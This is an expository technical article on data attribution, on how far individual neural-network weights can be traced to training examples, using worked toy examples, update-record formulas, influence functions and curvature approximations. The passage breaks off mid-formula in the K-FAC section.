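# Tracing Neural Network Weights Back to Training Data

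## What it means to trace a weight to training data

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A training program sets them to random values, then repeatedly changes them by small amounts that it computes from examples in the training data. Tracing a weight means working back from its final value to the examples, or the patterns across many examples, that produced it.

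A finished weight exactly equals its starting value plus the sum of all the changes that training made to it, and those changes came from identifiable examples. This link is hard to use for large models. Developers rarely record the changes. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) writes out a layer's weights with one term for every training input, but calls the result "not a practical form for regular settings" because it grows with the number of inputs. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) estimates that recomputing every example's contribution to a large language model would take about as much computation as pretraining, the long first training on general text. A person could seldom find a pattern in the resulting list, since a great many examples each change the weight a little. Researchers have had more success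 with larger units, in which many weights do one job together.

### One small network

A small spam filter might have two inputs, how often the word "free" occurs in an e-mail and how often "invoice" does. Two nodes, A and B, read both inputs. A node (or neuron) multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which in this filter turns negative sums into zero. The result for a given e-mail is the node's activation. An output node multiplies the activations of A and B by a further weight each and adds them up to give a score, which should be near 1 for spam and near 0 for ordinary mail. The network has six weights in total.

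Suppose that the weight from "free" to A starts at 0.2, that the weight from A to the output is 1, and that B has a negative weight on "free". On Monday an e-mail arrives that contains "free" once and doesn't contain "invoice". A's activation is 0.2 and B's is 0, so the score is 0.2. A person has marked the e-mail as spam, so the score should have been 1. The loss measures this error, here as half the squared difference, which is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes when the weights change. For the weight from "free" to A it is −0.8, so raising the weight slightly would lower the loss. Training moves the weight in the direction opposite to the gradient, by the size of the gradient times a number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.6.

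Four of the other five weights do not change on this e-mail because "invoice" was absent and B was inactive, which makes their gradients zero. The fifth, from A to the output, would change, but this example keeps it at 1 to shorten the arithmetic.

Real training differs mainly in scale. Each training step takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and changes all the weights at once. Every so often, the program saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint.

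Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention heads mainly carry information from one token's list to another's, while MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each token separately and contain nodes much like A and B. Each head and MLP layer adds its result to the lists, and later layers take the sum as input.

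Node A has two incoming weights. The largest model released with *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) has about 3.7 billion weights and 28 layers, with 8,192 MLP nodes in each layer, each taking 3,072 inputs. Tracing one of a node's weights means explaining a single number, while tracing the node means explaining why it is active on some inputs and inactive on others, which depends on all its incoming weights together and on the layers that feed it. A node may respond to one clear thing even if none of its weights, taken alone, reflects anything with a name. Many nodes also respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because networks store more features than they have nodes (superposition).

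### Four questions about one weight

Tracing a weight to training data can mean answering any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same weight.

Tracing a weight can mean finding which updates added up to it. On Tuesday the filter receives another spam e-mail just like Monday's. The score is now 0.6, the gradient −0.4 and the step +0.2, so the weight ends at 0.8. This final weight is the sum of the starting value, 0.2, and the recorded contributions of the two e-mails, 0.4 from Monday's and 0.2 from Tuesday's.

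The counterfactual effect of a training example is the difference between a weight's final value in the actual run and its final value in a run without that example. If the model trains on Tuesday's e-mail alone, the weight starts at 0.2, gains 0.4 and ends at 0.6, instead of the 0.8 it reaches with both e-mails. The counterfactual effect of Monday's e-mail is therefore 0.2, half its recorded contribution, because Tuesday's e-mail raises the weight more when Monday's is missing. The gap between the two measures grows with the number of similar examples. With ten such e-mails in a row, Monday's still has a recorded contribution of 0.4, but leaving it out lowers the final weight by less than 0.001. Retraining a large model once for each example is impractical, so researchers estimate the difference. They usually use the influence function, which, as Barez and colleagues explain, estimates how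 the parameters would change if one example counted slightly more. Methods that score training examples by their effect on a trained model are called training data attribution.

Tracing a weight can mean finding the regularity in the data that it reflects. Suppose the filter trains, in small steps, on thousands of e-mails that contain "free" once and no "invoice", and four fifths of them are spam. The weight on "free" settles near 0.8, because with this loss the best single score for such e-mails is the share that are spam. A different few thousand e-mails with the same share would give the same weight, so the proportion of spam explains the weight and no particular e-mail is essential.

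Something similar holds for parts of real language models. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training text behind induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Highly repetitive text, much of it LaTeX and XML code, had the most influence. When they retrained small models without the most influential examples (at most a tenth of the total), the heads formed later or more weakly, while removing the same number at random made almost no difference. The heads still eventually reached about the same strength. Chen and colleagues conclude that the influential examples affect how quickly the heads form, but that the heads come from the training data as a whole.

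*What does the weight do in the network?* In the spam filter, it makes A more active when "free" occurs, and A raises the score. This can be found without any training data. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) did so for a car-detecting node in an image-recognition network. For each position in the patch of image that the node reads, they generated a picture of what the incoming weights at that position respond to together. Windows appeared in the upper part of the patch and wheels below. They would have learned little from a single weight, since interpreting a weight requires knowing what the nodes at both ends represent. They compare the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the instructions are visible but the variable names are missing.

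We can know what a weight does without knowing how training produced it. The spam filter's weight of 0.8 works the same way whether it came from two e-mails or several thousand, and someone looking at the finished filter could not tell which.

### What the person tracing holds

How many of the four questions someone can answer depends on what they have in hand.

| In hand | Which updates added up? | What without some examples? | Which regularity? | What does it do? |
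|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the training run | Yes, by recording them | Yes, by retraining or by estimate | Yes, and changing the data tests the answer | Yes |
| Training data and checkpoints | Totals between checkpoints; single examples only by repeating the run | By estimate, or by retraining one stretch | Yes, by comparing weights with the data | Yes |
| Finished weights only | No | No | Only as a guess | Yes |

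Training computes the ingredients of each example's gradient and then discards them, but whoever controls the run can keep them. The software described in *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) stores a compressed version. In fine-tuning, a shorter training that adapts a finished model, this added 2.6% to the training time of a model with 1 billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. The two runs used different number formats, so the figures do not show how the added time grows with model size. The stored versions can be used to compare examples with one another, but they are far too small to rebuild the change in any one weight. For pretraining, a much bigger job, Cheng and colleagues estimated that compressed gradients for 60 billion training sequences would fill about a petabyte (a million gigabytes), which a large laboratory could store.

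Control also allows developers to act during training. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training runs as well as finished models, gives the example of a model that is starting to memorise sensitive text. Its developers could change the data before the memorisation becomes firm.

Outsiders can get the training data and checkpoints for a modest number of models. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* announced a family of language models with full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another family, with downloadable training datasets and the major intermediate checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia to study the order in which models learn skills, with a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens.

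The SwaFlow release includes more of the training record than most. Oba and colleagues published 386 full training states, from which anyone can resume a run, and code that regenerates the order of the training data. Together, these let anyone list the documents a model had been trained on by any checkpoint. But neighbouring states are mostly 40 billion tokens apart. Subtracting one from the next gives the total change in each weight over that stretch, not how much of the change came from each document. To find that out, someone would have to rerun the training between the two states and record how the weights change along the way.

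Most published models come without their training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases. All 14 that they classed as open source provided the training code and enough information to reproduce the data. None of the 27 that they classed as open-weight provided either. The split is so clean partly because access to code and data helped determine how a release was classed, and the 41 releases are a selection. Their comparison of successive releases within model families is more informative. The later release disclosed less about pretraining in 11 of 24 cases and more in only six.

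A missing model is easier to work around than missing training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers an outsider who has the training data but cannot inspect the model. Such a person can train a stand-in on the same data and use it to score the examples. The scores were close to the real model's when the stand-in had the same general architecture, even at a different size, but not when the architecture was different. A stand-in can therefore help with questions about a model's behaviour, but not about a particular weight, because its own weights are different numbers with a different history. Zhang and colleagues regard the task as largely unworkable without the training data, since there are no examples to score. An outsider can still try to guess whether a given text was in the training set, but that is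 a separate problem.

### Who wants a trace

Developers want traces so they can find the source of unwanted behaviour and choose better training data. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a free software library for data attribution, is meant for both uses. Traces can also expose misleading test results. Researchers used OLMo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make models seem to have improved more than they have, according to Ai2's *who gets to understand ai*.

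Authors and publishers want credit or payment for their data. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, give the example of compensating a publisher such as the New York Times. How much each source receives depends on whether credit follows recorded contributions or counterfactual effects. In the spam filter, Monday's and Tuesday's e-mails are identical, but by recorded contribution Monday's gets twice as much credit because it came first. By counterfactual effect each gets 0.2, although leaving out both would lower the weight by 0.6, so 0.2 of their joint effect is credited to neither. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, include a simpler criterion, under which any use of a creator's data in developing or running a model calls for attribution. Applying it requires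 a record of the data used, but no tracing. They also doubt whether people without technical training could use the results of methods that follow how the model actually works.

Safety auditors want to know where dangerous behaviour came from. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) proposed attribution as a way to link a model's safety failures to specific content in its training data. Barez and colleagues add that developers could then filter out such content before training the next model. Like debugging and payment, this kind of tracing starts from something the model does. Individual weights become relevant when the auditor also wants to know how the network produces the behaviour.

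Authors and outside auditors usually have the least information to work with. Cheng and colleagues say laboratories keep their training data private because competitors could copy their selection, rights holders could sue, and some of the data is personal or under contract. They expected most laboratories to use attribution internally to improve their own models, and thought it very unlikely that governments would force them to open it to the public.

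## Adding up the updates that produced a weight

The addition that gave the spam filter's weight of 0.8 works for every weight in a network of any size if training is plain gradient descent, where each step only moves the weights against the current gradient. Irie and colleagues trace the general formula to a 1964 paper related to the perceptron, an early one-layer network.

### One term for each input

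Most of a network's weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and returns the list y = Wx. The weight Wᵢⱼ, in row i and column j, connects input j to output i. Raising it slightly changes yᵢ by xⱼ times as much and leaves the other outputs as they were. The gradient for this weight is therefore the slope of the loss with respect to yᵢ, times xⱼ:

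∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) × xⱼ

It is convenient to fold the learning rate η and the minus sign of the training step into one quantity, the error signal eᵢ = −η ∂L/∂yᵢ, which is positive when a higher output would have lowered the loss. One step then adds eᵢxⱼ to the weight. For the whole matrix, the step adds e ⊗ x, the outer product of the two lists, which is a table with eᵢxⱼ in row i and column j. Adding one such table for every input that the layer received during training gives

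W = W₀ + Σ eₜ ⊗ xₜ

where W₀ is the starting matrix and t counts the inputs. A single weight is one entry of this sum:

Wᵢⱼ = (W₀)ᵢⱼ + Σ eₜᵢ xₜⱼ

Each product is large only if input j was strongly active when a change in output i would have changed the loss substantially. In a transformer, a linear layer processes each token separately, so a document of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 products for each weight, and their sum is the document's recorded contribution.

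The same sum also explains an activation. Multiplying both sides by a new input x gives

Wx = W₀x + Σ eₜ (xₜ · x)

The dot product xₜ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the same entries are large in both. The layer's output is what the untrained layer would have returned, plus the sum of all past error signals, each weighted by the dot product of the new input and the input that produced that error. Irie and colleagues call this the dual form of the layer. If a new input has a dot product of zero with every past input, training has not changed the layer's output for it.

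The formula holds separately for each linear layer of a deep network, whatever nonlinear functions lie between them. In the first layer, xₜ is the training example, but in higher layers it is the list of activations that the lower layers computed from the example, using the weights they had at that step. A sentence that occurs twice in the training data therefore leaves two different entries in the record.

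### The same example at different times

A small case shows how much an entry depends on what came before it. A layer has two inputs, one output and starting weights of (0, 0). The loss is half the squared difference between the target y and the output ŷ, and the learning rate is 0.5, so the error signal is 0.5 × (y − ŷ). Example A has input (1, 0) and target 1. Example B has input (1, 1) and target 0. Training uses A, then B, then A again.

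| Example | Output before the step | Error signal | Added to the weights | Weights after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| B | 0.5 | −0.25 | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, −0.25) |
| A | 0.25 | 0.375 | (0.375, 0) | (0.625, −0.25) |

The first weight ends at 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625, and B's recorded contribution to it is −0.25. For the input (1, 1), the dual form gives the same output as the final weights. The similarities to the three past inputs are 1, 2 and 1, so the output is 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.375.

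Without B, the first weight would have gained 0.5 and then 0.25, ending at 0.75. B's counterfactual effect is therefore −0.125, half its recorded contribution. The last step offset the other half, because B had increased the layer's error on A and so raised A's second contribution from 0.25 to 0.375. The record lists that extra 0.125 under A, although B caused it.

Moving B to another place in the sequence changes both measures:

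| Order | B's recorded contribution to the first weight | Final first weight | B's counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, A | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A, B, A | −0.25 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| A, A, B | −0.375 | 0.375 | −0.375 |

When B comes first, it contributes nothing, because the untrained layer already outputs B's target, 0. The layer has an error on B only after A has raised the first weight. The two measures agree when B comes last, because B can't affect any later steps.

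A recorded contribution therefore describes an example's effect at one moment of one training run. Subtracting it from the final weight doesn't show what the weight would have been without the example, because later updates would also have changed. Estimating those changes requires other tools, such as influence functions or metagradients (derivatives computed back through the whole run).

### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

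Developers seldom train language models with plain gradient descent. They often use AdamW, which combines momentum, a separate step size for each weight, and weight decay. Each of these makes it harder to work out how much each training example contributed to a weight.

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. At a typical setting of 0.9, an example's gradient counts for 0.1 in its own step, 0.09 in the next and 0.081 in the one after. About half of its effect has been applied after seven steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) derives the same exponential fading for a network's outputs. The updates can still be split by example, since an average is still a sum, but each example's contribution is spread over many steps, and most of it is added while the network trains on other data.

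Adam, the part of AdamW that sets the step sizes, makes it harder to divide a weight's updates among training examples. It divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients, and the square of a sum generally differs from the sum of the squares. Suppose two examples in the first batch have gradients of 3 and 1 for some weight. Adam's first step has the size of the learning rate η however large the gradient is, so the weight moves by η, just as it would have with either example alone. Crediting each example with the step it would have caused alone therefore gives a total of 2η, twice the actual step.

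The usual remedy is to take the divisor as given and split only the averaged gradient, so that the two examples get three quarters and one quarter of the step. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, used this to separate the part of each update that came from predicting the very next token from the parts that came from other predictions. They kept a running average for each part and divided all of them by the same number. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, split AdamW's updates by training example. In their scheme, an example with gradient g for some weight at step i contributes

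−Σ αₛ × (1 − β₁) β₁^(s−i) / (1 − β₁^(s+1)) × g / (√vₛ + ε)

to that weight, summed over step i and all later steps s. Here αₛ is the learning rate, β₁ is the momentum setting, vₛ is the running average of squared gradients, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor 1 − β₁^(s+1) corrects for the running average having started at zero.

These shares add up exactly, but they omit a batch's effect on the size of later steps. A batch with unusually large gradients for a weight raises vₛ, which shrinks that weight's updates, often for hundreds of steps afterwards. This effect appears in the entries of later examples, not in those of the batch that caused it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) notes that earlier methods of following the training path did not cover this effect at the level of single examples.

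Ignoring Adam altogether is worse. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) tested scores for how much each example contributes during a training run. Scores that assumed plain gradient descent had a correlation of about 0.11 with the true contributions under Adam. A corrected score, which also holds the optimizer's running averages fixed, had a correlation of more than 0.99.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the batch contains. Eichin, Du and colleagues record this shrinkage as a separate term that belongs to no example. One could instead apply it to every earlier contribution. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes one ten-thousandth of the weight, so 37% of a contribution is left after 10,000 steps. An example that added 0.4 before those steps would be recorded as 0.4 under the first convention and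 about 0.15 under the second, but the terms would add up to the same weight under both.

An exact account of the updates that produced a weight does not predict well what would happen with different data. Eichin, Du and colleagues tested their per-example scores and other methods on image-recognition networks, comparing them with the results of retraining on subsets of the data. None of the methods predicted those results well. Their scores did about as well as TracIn, a simpler method that multiplies gradients from different points in training, and slightly worse than TRAK, which works with compressed gradients.

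### The size of a full record

A square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights is common in language models with about 7 billion weights. Suppose such a matrix is trained on 4 trillion tokens, the amount used for EuroLLM-1.7B, an open model that Eichin, Du and colleagues studied. For every token, the record must include the layer's 4,096 inputs and 4,096 error signals. At two bytes a number, that is about 16 kilobytes per token and about 65 petabytes for the run. The finished matrix takes up 34 megabytes, roughly a two-billionth of the size of the record.

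Storing a single token's inputs and error signals separately takes much less space than storing the full table of their products, which is as large as the matrix. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) recommends separate storage for data that does not come in sequences. For text, separate storage can lose this advantage, because the products can be summed over the whole sequence into one table. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, that table takes half the space of the separate lists.

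Recording the updates to one weight takes far less storage. It requires a single product per token, or 8 terabytes in total, which fits on one hard drive. Adding up the products within each sequence of 4,096 tokens cuts this to about 2 gigabytes, but the record then shows only which sequence changed the weight, not which token. However, someone has to choose the weight before training starts.

The alternative is to train twice. Irie and colleagues suggest finishing a run, deciding what to look at, and repeating the run while keeping only the largest terms and the totals. This works only if the second run reproduces the first. Saving every part of every update would have taken too much disk space, so Rofin and colleagues used this approach with small transformers, repeating the run with the same starting weights, random seed and data order.

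Collecting the numbers takes fewer resources than storing them, and Nautiyal checked that gradients rebuilt from a layer's inputs and error signals match those from running each example separately. Compressing the gradients saves space, but *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, explains that compression is hard to combine with Adam. Adam treats each weight differently, while the usual random compression blends many weights into each stored number. The library therefore applies Adam's rule before compressing, which it can do only during training, while the optimizer's running averages for that step still exist. Someone who has saved only compressed raw gradients cannot apply Adam's rule to them later.

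### Matching a new input to stored ones

Irie and colleagues tried the dual form on networks small enough to record in full. One recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images, and had two hidden layers of 800 nodes each. They trained it by plain gradient descent for 3,000 steps of 128 images, which gave 384,000 stored inputs for each of the three linear layers. The same image often appeared more than once. The trained network classified 97% of the test images correctly.

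For each test image, they computed its similarity to every stored input, added up the similarities for each of the ten digits, and checked which digit had the highest total.

| Layer | Network right: total agrees with its answer | Network wrong: total agrees with its answer | Network wrong: total agrees with the true digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
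| Last | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

Chance agreement would be about 10%. When the network was wrong, the totals agreed with its answer about three times as often as with the true digit, so they reflect something about how the network decides. But the first layer's inputs are raw pixels, which training does not change, so its 75.1% agreement comes only from images of the same digit looking alike. The learned layers raise agreement by less than ten percentage points.

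The totals also include only the similarity xₜ · x and leave out the error signal eₜ, even though a very similar past image has no effect if its error was zero. Irie and colleagues tried multiplying by the size of the error signal and saw no consistent trend, presumably because the size doesn't indicate whether the error raised or lowered an output. Scores for single images were less informative than the totals. For one picture of a 6, some stored zeros scored at least as high as the stored sixes.

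In another experiment, a network learned to classify the digits and then pictures of clothing. Training on the clothing reduced its accuracy on digits from 97% to 45%. In the dual form, the sum still contains all the terms from the digit images, but the later terms from the clothing images outweighed them. Leaving out the clothing terms would restore the earlier performance. The network classified one clear picture of a 1 as class 3, which it had also learned to use for dresses. In the last layer, the terms from the stored dress images had the highest total.

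They also trained a small language model on WikiText-2, about 2 million words of Wikipedia. Given a test passage about a warship that began "Her principal", the most similar stored inputs came from three other articles on warships, at the words "Her main", "Her secondary" and "Her primary". A sentence about the singer Nina Simone with the same construction, "Her first hit song", was not among them, so the match depended on the subject as well as the grammar. The researchers inspected only a handful of examples by eye and gave no score over the whole test set.

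Irie and colleagues name several limits. The method works only if the record was kept during training. It can show which training inputs combine in a layer's output, but not how the combination becomes a meaningful answer. It also needs a lot of storage, which they estimate at 14 petabytes for the inputs to one attention layer of GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained on 300 billion tokens.

### Looking for the words behind a neuron

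The dual-form experiments start from a new input and look for related training data. The LessWrong post *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes an attempt to start from the weights instead. The experimenters used gradient descent to train a three-layer transformer with 12.2 million parameters on WikiText2. They recorded how much each 35-token passage changed each weight, except those in the large matrices that convert between tokens and the network's internal vectors. The record took up 882 gigabytes.

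They had first recorded one change per batch of 20 passages and found no visible relation between the changes and the text. They then recorded the changes for each passage separately, kept only the largest at every step, positive or negative, and collected the passages behind them for each weight. Next, they looked for words that were unusually common in those passages. Counting words produced "the" and "of", while comparing frequencies with the full dataset produced rare fragments such as "gy" and "krist". After several other attempts, they settled on a filter for words that were both fairly frequent and over-represented. For one weight, it returned "slam", "finals", "scoring" and "federer".

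Weights with large changes often belonged to the same neuron, so the experimenters pooled the passages for each neuron. One neuron in the last layer had changed sharply on passages containing "war", and also on some with "church" or "storm". Another had changed sharply on passages with "season", "league" and "game". To test such links, the experimenters switched a neuron off and counted how often the predicted word changed. The model predicted "war" in 232 cases with the "war" neuron on, off or both, and switching it off changed the prediction in 56% of them. For the "season" neuron, the prediction changed in only 14% of 130 such cases.

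In the published examples for the "war" neuron, switching it off made the model predict "war" where the word did not belong, so the neuron had apparently been suppressing the word there. The record had identified a word the neuron affects, but it could not show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses that word, because the filter ignored the sign of the changes.

The method flagged 46 neurons, and 23 of them, about 2% of the neurons in the network's MLP layers, had some link to particular words. All 23 were in the last layer, where neurons act most directly on the choice of the next word. The experimenters found nothing they could interpret in the attention heads. They did show that the record can identify neurons that looking for extreme activations would miss, because the "war" neuron was not among the most or least active neurons on that word. The post doesn't include a comparison with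 randomly picked neurons, which would show how often the word filter and the switching-off test agree by chance.

They estimate that the same record for a model with 175 billion parameters would take 490 exabytes (490 million terabytes) before compression. They also point out that, even with more storage, a search for large changes in single weights will miss any feature that training builds by changing many weights slightly.

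### When the terms cancel

Even a complete record of the contributions to a weight would be hard to interpret. Suppose a weight receives a million contributions, each either +0.001 or −0.001. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 1 in size, because the sum of random steps grows in proportion to the square root of their number. If a real tendency in the data instead makes 500,500 contributions positive and 499,500 negative, the total is also 1. That is only 500 more positive contributions than an even split would give, and chance often produces a surplus that large. You therefore could not tell from the record of one run whether the weight reflected chance or a real tendency in the data.

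Unlike coin tosses, actual contributions depend on each other, since earlier changes affect later errors. An entry may therefore be large only because it undoes another one. In the sequence A, B, A, a third of the last contribution repaired damage from B. Many of the largest entries in the record would be such repairs.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how strongly gradients oppose one another in language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. For each weight, they took the gradients from many tokens at one point in training and computed

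D = 1 − |sum of the gradients| / sum of their absolute values

D is 0 if all the tokens push the weight the same way and 1 if they cancel completely. For the contributions 0.5, −0.25 and 0.375 from the worked example, D is 0.44. The average of D over weights was high from the start and approached 1 early in training, at about the time the loss began to fall much more slowly. At a value of 0.99, the net push on a weight is a hundredth of the total pushing. Mircea and colleagues approximated the per-token gradients and measured cancellation at single moments, so the figure does not give the cancellation over a whole run, but it suggests that even one batch's entries for a weight mostly cancel each other.

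Some of this opposition is systematic. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, compared passages that the Pythia models can repeat word for word with passages the models had not memorised. Each set included 32 passages that occur more than five times in the training data and 32 that occur at most five times. At a series of checkpoints, the researchers simulated an update on a batch containing the passage. They then measured how well each part of the update agreed with the direction that would improve the model's prediction of that passage, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

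In the 1-billion-parameter model, the update from the passage itself scored 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare memorised ones and about 0.18 for the rest. From step 256 onwards, the other data in the batch worked against the frequent memorised passages and was roughly neutral towards the other groups. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues conclude that the frequent memorised passages need repetition because other training data keeps overwriting them. A full record of the updates would therefore show large contributions from such a passage and large opposing ones from unrelated text, while the finished weights hold only the difference. The researchers had to reconstruct the updates because the Pythia release does not include the optimizer's running averages. They left out momentum and estimated Adam's divisor from other samples of the data.

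A weight can still reflect a pattern when the entries in its update record largely cancel out. The pattern then lies in a slight tendency in one direction across millions of entries, so the largest entries may be unrelated to it. Finding this tendency requires grouping the entries by some property of the text, such as its topic or the next word, and checking whether the group totals differ by more than chance would explain. Someone has to guess the property first, because the record doesn't identify it. For some simple networks, researchers can skip the record and calculate the final weights directly from statistics of the data.

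## Estimating a weight's value had some data been left out

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates what a weight would have been without a given example by treating the whole training run as a function. The input is a list w of multipliers, one for each training example's loss. Setting every multiplier to 1 gives the actual run, and setting an example's multiplier to 0 leaves that example out. The output is θ, the list of the network's final weights.

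The starting weights and the order of the data stay fixed, because random differences between runs would otherwise obscure the effect of the data on one particular model. This is essential for a single weight, since the weight in the same position may have a quite different function in a run with other starting values.

The Jacobian, J = ∂θ/∂w, is a table of derivatives with one row for each weight in the network and one column for each training example. Each entry is the rate at which one weight's final value changes with one example's multiplier. A row therefore gives every example's effect on one weight, and a column gives one example's effect on every weight.

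### Slopes in a three-step run

The run on examples A, B and A, which left the first weight at 0.625, is short enough to differentiate by hand. Let b be B's multiplier. The first step adds 0.5 to the first weight, the second adds −0.25b and the third adds 0.25 + 0.125b, so the weight ends at

0.75 − 0.125b

The slope is −0.125, half of B's recorded contribution. It matches the effect of removing B, since the weight ends at 0.75 when b is 0 and at 0.625 when b is 1.

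The match is exact because the weight depends on b in a straight line. Example A occurs twice in the run, and with a multiplier a it leaves the first weight at 0.75a − 0.125a². The slope at a = 1 is 0.5, but leaving A out lowers the weight by 0.625, to 0. The full Jacobian of this run is:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Second weight | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Adding up the slopes of several examples can also give a poor estimate of the effect of leaving them all out. The slopes of the spam filter's two identical e-mails add up to 0.4, but leaving out both lowers the weight by 0.6. Slopes predict the effect of removing data well only when that data is a small part of what shaped the weight.

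### The influence function

The influence function estimates these slopes without following the run. It assumes that training ended at a minimum of the average loss, where the average gradient is zero. Suppose that one example, with gradient g, now counts slightly more, by an amount ε. The weights must move by some small δ to a new minimum. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the resulting change in the average gradient as Hδ. At the new minimum this change has to cancel the extra gradient:

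Hδ + εg = 0, so δ = −εH⁻¹g

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n. The example's estimated effect on the weights, its column of J, is therefore −H⁻¹g/n.

The formula can be checked on a spam filter with one weight. Suppose the filter trains on 1,000 e-mails that each contain "free" once, 800 of them spam, until the weight settles at 0.8. The curvature is 1, and the gradient is −0.2 for a spam e-mail and 0.8 for an ordinary one. By the formula, each spam e-mail raises the weight by 0.0002 and each ordinary one lowers it by 0.0008. Training without one spam e-mail would actually give a weight of 799/999, which is 0.0002002 lower than 0.8.

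The chain rule extends the estimate to any quantity φ that someone measures on the finished network:

effect on φ ≈ −(1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ g

Researchers usually choose the loss on a test example as φ. If φ is instead the value of weight j, then ∇φ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position j, and the formula gives that weight's row of J. Computing this row takes one calculation with H⁻¹ and then one dot product for each training example.

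The formula assumes that the weights are at a true minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it (H is positive definite). Neural networks break both assumptions. Developers often stop training early, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out, and the loss surface has no single lowest point. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add in *Under the Influence* that this surface is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. In a flat direction the curvature is zero and H has no inverse.

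The formula can be inaccurate when training stops early. The three-step run ended at (0.625, −0.25), far from the minimum at (1, −1). At that point, the formula estimates B's effect as 0 on the first weight and −0.375 on the second, but the true effects are −0.125 and −0.25. B still affects the first weight after three steps, but it would not with enough training, because A alone would bring that weight to 1.

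### Damping and flat directions

The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which is computed as if the network's outputs changed linearly with the weights and therefore never has negative curvature, and then to add a small number λ, the damping, to the curvature in every direction. The formula then divides an example's push by c + λ instead of by the curvature c alone. This has a large effect in flat directions, where c is small compared with λ, and little effect where the curvature is high.

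Suppose "free" and "offer" nearly always occur together in the training e-mails. The data then determines the sum of their weights well and the difference poorly. Say the curvature is 2 in the direction where both weights rise and 0.001 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. A rare e-mail with only one of the words affects both the sum and the difference. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces its estimated effect on the sum by 4%, but cuts its estimated effect on the difference to about a ninth. The estimate for either weight alone therefore depends mostly on λ, while the estimate for the score of an e-mail with both words is nearly the same under either setting, because that score depends only on the sum.

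An influence function may therefore estimate a single weight much worse than it estimates the loss. This is inferred from the formula, not from experiments. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives a related, extreme mathematical example in which training is wildly unstable but the measurement taken afterwards cancels the instability, so the measured result is easy to predict even though the weights are not.

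The formula also doesn't determine the right λ. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, a large comparison of attribution methods, found that most are sensitive to certain settings. Sindlinger and colleagues also note that the standard remedies change what the formula estimates, so the estimate no longer corresponds to retraining without the example.

### Making the curvature manageable

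A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights. Its curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, about 280 trillion in all, so the matrix is far too large to store or invert. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) reduces the problem in three steps.

K-FAC first ignores curvature between layers, so each layer has its own matrix. The gradient from one input to a layer is the outer product of two lists, the inputs x and the slopes s of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The curvature between two weights is therefore an average, over the data, of two slopes multiplied by two inputs. K-FAC replaces this average with the product of two averages, one for slopes and one for inputs, as if slopes and inputs varied independently. The matrix S holds the average product of every pair of slopes, and X holds the same for inputs. Each has 17 million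 entries, and a computer can invert them separately.

Without damping, the estimated effect of one input on the weight from input j to output i is then

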